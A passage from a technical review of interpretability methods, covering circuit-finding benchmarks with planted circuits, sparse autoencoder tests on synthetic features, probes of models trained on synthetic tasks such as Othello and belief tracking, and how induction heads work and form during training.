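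|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, ablating to averages | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, patching from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with steps between inputs best on average over CMD and CPR, but several other methods did better on the planted circuit. Patching every connection separately gave the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranked the planted connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method sometimes does badly because they could run it on only a few examples and because the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. The AUROC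 scores come from just one planted model, so they are weak evidence about which method is best. They do suggest that a method can find faithful circuits in one model and fail to identify the true connections in another.

In the track for variables, the researcher proposes an algorithm and uses a method to locate one of its variables in the model. For addition, the variable might be the carried digit, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the method has found this variable, patching its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

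| Method | Position of the right option, Gemma-2 2B | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Selected neurons | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Selected SAE features | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
| Whole activation | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

"Neurons" here are single entries of the activation. DAS generally did best, and SAE features were generally no better than neurons, although a learned mask chose the most useful features and neurons. DAS had an advantage because it trains its directions to maximise the score used in this comparison, and such training can inflate effects.

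The scores in this track are not measured against a known mechanism, because Mueller and colleagues proposed the algorithms themselves. This makes low scores especially hard to interpret. All methods scored poorly on the carried 1, and at chance on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no variable for the carry, or may store it nonlinearly. If the carry had been planted in the model, the same scores would be evidence against the methods.

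A competition on MIB later in 2025 brought further gains. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best new circuit methods combined several existing ones or dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. But the results table has no score on the planted circuit for any of the new methods, so it shows only that faithfulness improved, not that the methods got better at recovering a known circuit. In the other track, the gains came from low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. Nonlinear maps need particular caution, because Sutter and colleagues found that they could reach nearly perfect scores even on untrained models.

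### Sparse autoencoders and known features

INTERPBENCH is a poor test for SAEs because its models have so few features. Researchers instead generate artificial activations without a transformer. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) creates 16,384 features, each with a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time, on average. The activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by a strength. Some features are common, but most are rare. Many form hierarchies, so that a feature for "golden retriever" could be active only when the one for "dog" is.

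Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each of an SAE's 4,096 features to the closest true feature and computed F1, which combines the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct with the share of the true feature's activations that it detects. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained with labels on the 4,096 most common true features reached 0.974, so a linear method could detect those features accurately.

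How closely an SAE reconstructed the activations was a poor guide to how well it recovered the true features. The matching pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the true features overlapped more, the matching pursuit SAE's reconstructions improved while its features got worse.

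*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much worse result. In its test, 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 features. When feature frequencies varied realistically, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per activation, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

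The two tests differ in difficulty as well as scoring. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions but only about 0.04 in 768, so features interfere more in the smaller space. Nobody knows which setting is closer to a language model, because nobody knows how many features one has or how often they occur together. So although the 7–9% result shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features, it doesn't estimate what share of features SAEs find in real models.

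Researchers can also use known features to test the benchmarks for comparing SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and checked whether the usual scores rise with the match between learned and true directions. A score based on predicting labels from a few SAE features mostly did. On labels that combined several features, its rank correlation with this match was 0.87 when the probe could use 16 SAE features. But on labels for single features, nearly every SAE scored above 99%, though the match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

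Two other scores failed. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing a few SAE features damages the probe for one class but spares those for related classes. At its standard setting, it had almost no correlation with the true match (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting features can make a biased probe less biased. Chanin also tested an artificial SAE with the correct directions and activations for 4,096 true features, and it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on the standard version of this score. With more features deleted, better SAEs tended to score lower. At some settings, both scores also fell during the training of SAEs on a real language model, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to artificial data.

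### What a pass or a failure is worth

Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement. A method that can't find one simple algorithm in a tiny transformer is unlikely to find the right one among thousands in a large model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument about SAEs. Their data has linear features by construction, so nonlinear features can't explain the SAEs' failures.

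A method's failure on a model with a planted algorithm is weaker evidence against the method if the cause is peculiar to that model, as the small gradients in INTERPBENCH might be. Researchers can check for this by planting the same algorithm in another way or, as Chanin did, by looking for the same failure in an ordinary model.

Success on a planted model supports a method only as far as that model resembles a natural one in the respects that matter to the method. A method that reads single entries of the residual stream might do well on a Tracr model but fail if the activations were rotated, even though the algorithm would be the same. In INTERPBENCH's strict models, training keeps components outside the circuit from carrying information about the answer, so none can serve as an undiscovered backup. A perfect score on INTERPBENCH therefore doesn't show that a method can handle backups like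 those in GPT-2.

Planted data is more convincing if it reproduces patterns seen in real models. SynthSAEBench reproduces several. For instance, Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested subsets of the features must each reconstruct the activation, learn the best features despite poor reconstructions, as they do on language models. This supports using the data to compare types of SAE, but it is weaker support for the exact scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in the planted data.

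Resemblance matters even more for a method that learns from planted circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on models with known circuits to predict which connections belong to the circuit of a new model. They tried to add 30 models to those of INTERPBENCH, but only 8 passed their check that the training had worked. On 16 models held out of training, the predictor reached a median AUROC of 0.946. It may have learned what circuits look like in general, or only patterns that this kind of training produces. We can't tell which from the held-out models, because they come from the same procedure. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models trained this way. They know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so they recommend testing on real models with measures such as faithfulness.

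## What do small models trained on synthetic tasks show about probes?

Researchers who train a small transformer on a synthetic task know the task but not the solution the model will learn, whereas they know both when they plant an algorithm in the model. A short program can compute the right answers and any intermediate fact, such as the state of a game board, so the labels for a probe contain no errors. But the model may learn a solution nobody expected, as happened with modular addition.

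### Reasoning trees in attention weights

*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces MechanisticProbe, which tests whether a model reaches an answer through a particular series of steps. In the paper's synthetic task, a model must find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. Hou and colleagues suppose that the model first selects the k smallest numbers and then picks the largest of those. They represent these steps as a tree, with the selected numbers as leaves and the answer as the root. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8, and every copy answered more than 91% of new lists correctly.

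The probe reads attention weights at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. It averages the weights over the heads in each layer, which leaves 12 values for each number in the list, one per layer. Two nearest-neighbour classifiers then label the numbers. Such a classifier has no weights to train. It finds the labelled examples with the most similar values and gives the new case their most common label. The selection classifier decides whether a number is among the k smallest. The ordering classifier receives only numbers that are, and decides which of them is the answer. Hou and colleagues correct each classifier's F1 for what it achieves on a GPT-2 with random weights:

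score = (F1 on the model − F1 on the random model) / (1 − F1 on the random model)

The table shows the results for k = 2, in per cent.

| GPT-2 | Correct answers | Selection F1 | Selection score | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 48.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained | 0 | 51.61 | 5.88 | 20.65 |
| Fine-tuned | 99.42 | 96.77 | 93.71 | 98.05 |

Pretrained GPT-2 is a useful comparison because its training data contained plenty of numbers but it can't do the task. Its contrast with the fine-tuned model is weaker for larger k. At k = 7, the selection score was 25.87 before fine-tuning and 76.61 after, so a model can score about 25 without ever giving a right answer.

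In the fine-tuned models, the selection score was high in the first few layers, while the ordering score stayed low until layer 10. This fits the proposed order of steps. But the ordering score is the weaker evidence, because a model using almost any method that ends by copying the answer from the list would attend to the answer in late layers.

Hou and colleagues removed heads to test whether the models use this attention. Some heads focus on numbers of a particular rank wherever they appear in the list, and others focus on particular positions. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the 40% most focused on position hardly affected it, so GPT-2 needs the heads that respond to size. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number would need such heads, and the experiment doesn't test whether the answer depends on first selecting the k smallest.

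They then applied the probe to LLaMA 7B, with four solved examples in each prompt. ProofWriter problems give a list of facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion is true. The ARC science questions come with reasoning steps written by people. Here the selection classifier predicts which statements are needed for the answer, and the ordering classifier predicts the step at which each one enters the reasoning.

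| Problems | Correct answers | Selection score | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 |
| ARC, one step | 56.32 | 97.49 | 61.73 |

The selection score is a poor guide to whether LLaMA solves the problem. It was lowest where the model got 86% right and highest where it got 56% right. Wording may be part of the reason, since a statement that shares words with the question could attract attention whether or not the model reasons with it. The random baseline can't fully correct for this or other confounds.

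Across 2,048 random samples of ProofWriter problems, the ordering score had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy, compared with 0.27 for the selection score. Hou and colleagues also negated one irrelevant statement in each problem, which should not change the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10% in samples with an ordering score below 0.7 and rose by around 4% in samples with high scores. The link between the ordering score and accuracy is only a correlation, and the number of statements could explain some of it, since longer lists lowered both.

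Averaging over heads also hides any differences in what individual heads do. The ProofWriter trees have at most one step. Even the number task doesn't show what a model learns from the task alone, because GPT-2 had already been trained on web text.

### Finding a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model from scratch to write out the path from the root of a tree to a goal node. Each prompt lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, followed by the goal and the root. The model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of new ones.

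The difficulty is choosing the right branch at a fork. Working upwards from the goal avoids this, because every node has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that the model does exactly that. Suppose the tree contains the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→5 and 5→8, the path has reached node 1, and the goal is 8:

1. In layer 1, the head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of "8" in 5→8 also holds 5. It copies the goal to the current position as well.
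2. In layer 2, the head at the current position finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies its start, 5.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies 3.
4. In layer 4, the head finds the edge that ends in 3 and copies 1. This is the current node, so the next step is 3.

The paper calls the heads in layers 2 to 4 of this example deduction heads. A deduction head copies the token before the earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas an induction head copies the token after it. With six layers, the model can take at most five steps upwards.

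The account predicts where probes should succeed and fail. At the end of an edge, a linear probe for the whole edge had an F1 of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. At the start of an edge, the F1 reached only 0.19, because the start comes before the end and can't attend to it. At the current position, the F1 of a probe for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

For the later steps, they used causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input. If the hypothesis is right, the two outputs should be interchangeable. For example, the head in layer 3 should write the node two edges above the goal, so they replaced its output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place. If the head passed on anything else that the model needed, performance would drop. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its performance. A head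 that did nothing would also pass this test, so the result is convincing mainly in combination with the probes and the attention patterns.

On longer paths, the hypothesis still described the first four heads well but failed for the last two. On these paths, the model also works upwards from other nodes, using positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and then joins the partial paths. A linear probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 of 0.93, although its labels came from the model's own attention patterns rather than from the task. Patching these positions from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a clear effect beyond that. This is the best evidence that the model uses the partial paths, because the effect begins where the limit of five steps predicts it should.

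The last two heads also raise the logits of the current node's children that are not leaves. When the goal is too far away, this helps the model guess. Once Brinkmann and colleagues accounted for this effect in their scrubbing test, the model kept most of its performance at all path lengths.

The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, though the training prompts listed them in random order. The model also uses different tokens for a node when it starts an edge and when it ends one, which probably makes the matching easier. Brinkmann and colleagues don't know whether large language models solve such problems in the same way.

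### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, so the training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. They trained another model without any games that open on square C5, which make up about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the performance.

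Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network but still about 25% on the random one. They concluded that the model represents the board, but in a nonlinear way.

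Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the probe's labels, from a disc's colour to whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In their tests of the same model, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy for ownership but at most 75.0% for colour.

| Player to move | Owner | Colour |
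|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

Suppose the model stores the owner as +1 or −1 along one direction and the player to move as +1 or −1 along another. Colour is then the product of the two. A linear probe fails because no weighted sum of them separates black from white. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product itself, and the earlier probe evidently did this part of the computation.

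Both groups tested their probes by editing the model's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal with that square changed. The average number of wrong or missing moves was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues added the linear direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

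These interventions are strong evidence that the model uses the board, but they couldn't show whether colour or ownership labels fit the model better, because at any given move, turning a black disc white is the same edit as changing its owner. Nanda and colleagues had other evidence for ownership. Some attention heads attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves, which is useful for tracking who owns each disc.

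A correct board also doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the board right, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board in these later positions still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves. Late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal, a simpler cue may often be enough.

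An accurate probe also doesn't reveal how the model works out the board. Later work suggests that the model uses many local rules rather than one compact procedure that applies everywhere. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in an early layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs before, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the model presumably correct it.

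To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board and the last move. Each tree checks at most four conditions, such as whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. To test the rules, they chose two patterns of discs that each make the same move legal, then set the neurons for one pattern to zero. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with that pattern, compared with 7.9% of positions with the other.

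The neurons therefore do something close to what their trees describe. But local rules are probably only part of the algorithm. The move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions, so the model must have other ways of finding it. More than half of the layer's neurons also had no good tree, and Singh and colleagues mention evidence of circuits that track changes of ownership across the whole board.

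The board representation appears in more than one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from all of them.

### Predicting the shape of a belief

A board is in a definite state, but with other data the best a model can do is track probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens, so the observer's belief about the current state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state.

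One of their illustrations repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three states, depending on which of these comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point should update as follows:

| Digits seen | Belief that next comes the fixed 0, the fixed 1, the random digit | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
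| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

In general, if η is the current belief, written as a row, the belief after token x is

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1)

The entry in row i and column j of Tₓ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs after all possible sequences from a process called Mess3 form a fractal, which Shai and colleagues could calculate without examining a network. They trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs. The regression's predictions reproduced the fractal.

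A regression with many inputs might produce a convincing picture by accident, so "Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" reports several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in held-out data when the regression was fitted to only 20% of the examples. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

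Different beliefs can predict the same next token. In the table, the observer who has seen nothing and the one who has seen "1, 0" both give 0 a probability of 1/2, but their beliefs differ. A model trained to predict the next token might discard such differences. To check, Shai and colleagues used a process that repeatedly generates two random digits followed by their XOR, in which many different beliefs predict the same next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This is better evidence than the Mess3 fractal that the model keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token, because in Mess3 the next-token predictions largely preserve the distances between beliefs. But no single layer contained the full set of beliefs for the XOR process.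 The regression found them only when given the activations of all layers together.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the beliefs. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network by moving the activations towards a chosen belief and comparing the network's next-token probabilities with those the belief implies. The directions for these moves came from ordinary regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights) and DAS. Errors in the table are mean squared errors.

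| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after intervention | Variance along the directions | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

The probe that read the beliefs most accurately found directions that barely affect the output. The reason lies in the weight that a regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

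weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty, n is the number of examples, and λ = 0 gives ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.1. More data wouldn't have solved the problem here, because Emneby and colleagues used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. They found the same pattern for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where intervening along the ordinary regression's direction did no better than not intervening at all.

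So the Mess3 network has directions that carry beliefs and affect its predictions, but an accurate probe can miss them. The close match between ridge regression and DAS is not fully independent evidence, because Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the best intervention results. They also intervened at the final normalization, where little remains except the output matrix, so the experiment tests how the network turns a belief into a prediction but not how it updates the belief. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) presents a theory of the updating, in which attention moves information about beliefs between positions. The theory predicts intermediate activations.

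Belief probes also need a control for simpler kinds of knowledge. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on text with a hidden variable that switches between eight states. A linear probe recovered the beliefs of an ideal observer. But a probe of a control model that had seen the eight states just as often scored within about 0.08 in R², since a model that recognises the states can tell which one is active after enough text. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the first model learned how one state leads to the next.

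### Choosing what to look for

All four lines of work compare a probe's results with something the researchers specified in advance, but some of these predictions could have failed more easily than others. Few accounts of the path-finding model would predict that a probe scores perfectly at one end of an edge and poorly at the other. A fractal is also unlikely to appear by chance. By contrast, many accounts of LLaMA would predict that it attends to the statements relevant to a question.

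Researchers can know a task exactly and still not know which labels a probe should predict. A ProofWriter problem might state that Erin is cold, that cold people are rough and that rough people are white. A model could conclude that Erin is white by first inferring that she is rough or by first combining the two rules. Hou and colleagues could not tell which reasoning tree to look for in such cases, so they left out trees with more than one step, about 30% of the data. Hidden Markov models raise a similar problem, because infinitely many of them generate the same tokens. Shai and colleagues argue for using the beliefs of the smallest one as labels, since these correspond to distinct predictions about all future tokens. But a hand-built transformer solves the XOR process without representing these beliefs linearly, so a linear probe for them would fail even though the transformer's predictions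 are perfect.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white seem the obvious labels for an Othello board, so a researcher could have tried linear probes only for colour and concluded that the model has no good representation of the board. They also imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe could recover the squared distance exactly from this neuron, but the distance itself only approximately.

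## How does an induction head work, and when does training produce one?

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated pattern. Elhage and colleagues were the first to describe these heads, which they found in transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. In later studies, researchers tracked the mechanism through training and, in one case, built a working copy by hand.

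### Two heads and one match

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trace the circuit on "a b c a b":

1. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the position before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "c" now also carries "preceded by b".
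2. At the second "b", the induction head computes a query from the current token. The keys at earlier positions come from the "preceded by" information, so the query matches the key at "c".
3. The induction head copies "c" to the current position and raises its logit.

Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0. The softmax then gives these attention weights at the last position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
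|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Preceded by | – | a | b | c | a |
| Score for the query "b" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The circuit compares tokens by identity and ignores their meaning, so it can complete a pair that never occurred in the training data.

### Why one layer is normally too few

In a one-layer model, the key at "c" can depend only on "c" and its position, so it can't show that "b" came before. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer model without feed-forward parts combines two kinds of fixed association. The first links the current token to the next, as when "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. The second also involves one earlier token. For example, "queen" somewhere earlier in the text might make "crown" likelier after "the". They found induction heads only in models with at least two attention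 layers.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a limit on what a one-layer transformer can do. Suppose Alice has k bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She has to send at least k bits to be sure Bob can work out his bit. They could try to send fewer bits by using a one-layer transformer that does the induction task. Its input would contain all of Alice's bits, with a question mark from Bob just before the one he wants and another at the end. The correct output is the bit after the first question mark.

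Each head's output at the end is a weighted average over the tokens, so Alice can compute her tokens' contribution in advance and send Bob only the totals. The message's length is proportional to hmp, where h is the number of heads, m the number of entries in an activation and p the number of bits of precision. The message must be at least k bits long, so hmp must grow in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, Alice can't compute her contribution in advance, because the first layer can mix Bob's question mark into the activation at the next bit. A two-layer transformer can do the task with constant h and m, and with p growing only as the logarithm of the length.

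One layer with 12 heads, 768 entries and 16-bit numbers has an hmp of about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out success at ordinary lengths such as 1,024 tokens. The evidence that one-layer models fail in practice comes from training them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also reports a direct test of the explanation, using a modified architecture in which each key includes information from the preceding token. This change lets a single layer implement an induction head. A one-layer model with the change went through the sudden improvement that accompanies induction heads, while an ordinary one-layer model did not. A two-layer model with the change improved earlier than an ordinary two-layer model.

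### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers feed it L random tokens twice in a row. They then measure how much each head attends to the token an induction head should copy:

prefix-matching score = (1/L) Σᵢ α(i, i − L + 1), for i = L + 1 to 2L

Here α(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In "a b c a b c", L is 3, so at position 5 (the second "b") the formula counts the attention to position 3 (the first "c"). A perfect head scores 1. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of the language doesn't help the model predict the second half.

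Fittschen and colleagues use 128 tokens and give the chance level as 1/128, or about 0.008. A head that spread its attention evenly would score slightly less, about 0.005, because it would have more than 128 positions to cover in the second half. Their untrained model scored about 0.006. With 50 tokens, the default in a common software library, even attention would score about 0.014, so scores can only be interpreted if the sequence length is known. Fittschen and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, a cut-off that is far above chance but still arbitrary.

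The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, not what it copies. Separate weight matrices control the two, so a head could attend to the right token and write something useless. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) therefore also reports logit attribution, which measures only the head's direct effect on the logit of the right token, compared with other tokens in the sequence. On natural text, the two scores rose at about the same time in training, and the model's accuracy on repeated sequences improved slightly later. On some artificial data, however, other measures showed partly induction-like behaviour where the prefix-matching score showed none.

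### What has to form first

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences in which each character depended on the one before, usually following the statistics of Shakespeare's plays. The exceptions were the characters that came after a few "trigger" characters. Within a sequence, a given trigger was always followed by the same character, but that character changed from one sequence to the next. From a trigger's second occurrence onward, a two-layer model predicted the next character with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were fixed throughout training, and 95% if they varied between sequences. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

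The second-layer head matched only the trigger characters when the triggers were fixed, but any repeated character when they varied. A prefix-matching test on random characters would probably give a head trained on fixed triggers a low score, even though it performs induction on those triggers.

To find out which part forms first, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network until induction depended on three weight matrices. The first makes a head attend to the preceding position, the second matches the query to the "preceded by" information, and the third turns the copied character into an output. Because they could write down the input–output pairs each matrix should store, their probe needed no training. It multiplied each matrix by its input vectors and checked whether each result was closest to the right output vector.

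The output matrix had to learn first, since the other two learned nothing until it had. It can learn while attention is still spread evenly, because the character that belongs after a trigger is certain to appear somewhere in the earlier text, while other characters may not. Once the output matrix works, attending to the right place improves the prediction, so the matching matrix and then the previous-token matrix can learn. Late in training, some probe scores fell slightly. Bietti and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward layer had begun to use the induction head's output, which would make the list of expected pairs slightly wrong.

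Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, used sequences in which no single continuation is certain. Each sequence came from a new Markov chain, a process in which the current token determines the probabilities of the next. A model has to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself. With k possible tokens, the best estimate is essentially

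P(next is j | current is i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij counts how often j has followed i, and N_i counts everything that has followed i. Suppose the sequence so far is "a b a a b a", with only two possible tokens. "b" has followed "a" twice and "a" has followed "a" once, so the next token is "b" with a probability of 3/5. Counting single tokens would favour "a", which makes up four of the six.

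An induction head can do this calculation by spreading its attention over all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of "a", because the average then reflects how often each one followed "a". Two-layer models learned this in three phases. They first gave all tokens the same probability, then predicted from single-token counts, and after a long plateau switched quickly to pair counts. One-layer models never switched to pair counts.

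The single-token solution seems to delay the better one. Models learned much faster from chains in which single-token counts carried no information, even when Edelman and colleagues tested them on the original chains. A mathematical analysis of a simplified model also predicted that the first layer would temporarily favour positions an odd number of steps back, although only the position one step back is useful. The transformers showed this pattern shortly before their final improvement, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of how they learn.

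### Why the change is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer models on short sequences of images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two images with random labels, then a third image of the same kind as one of them, which the model had to label. At first the model guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as several second-layer heads learned induction.

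They divide the circuit into three parts:

- the previous-token head, which attends one position back and copies what it finds
- the match between the induction head's query and the right key
- the copying of the label to the output

Researchers studied each part of the induction mechanism by fixing the others at their ideal behaviour from the start of training. Each part improved smoothly when it was the only one left to learn, but the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly when parts had to develop together.

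A toy calculation shows why. Let three numbers a, b and c stand for the strengths of the parts, and let training minimise ½(1 − abc)². The gradient pushes a upwards with a strength of

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, 90 times as large. Each part learns slowly until the others work, and then all of them improve quickly. So the seemingly abrupt change doesn't require an abrupt change in the data.

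Singh and colleagues found that copying took much longer to learn when they increased the number of labels, although earlier work had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy to learn. The extra labels did not slow the learning of matching. Increasing the number of image classes did, without slowing copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could likewise delay induction heads in language models.

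Like GPT-2's name movers, the induction heads in these models can substitute for one another. Accuracy was about 98% with the strongest head removed, and about the same with that head alone. Models with a single second-layer head could learn the task, but models with eight learned it faster.

### When induction heads form on natural text

Aoyama and colleagues wanted to predict when a language model's prefix-matching score begins to rise. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text and also measured existing Pythia models of up to 7 billion. Their formula for the number of training tokens is

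N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the batch size, the number of sequences in each update of the weights, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence.

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.7 and 13.9. Their product is about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With a batch of 512, the formula gives about 407 million tokens but only 780 updates. With a larger batch, the heads therefore form after more tokens but fewer updates.

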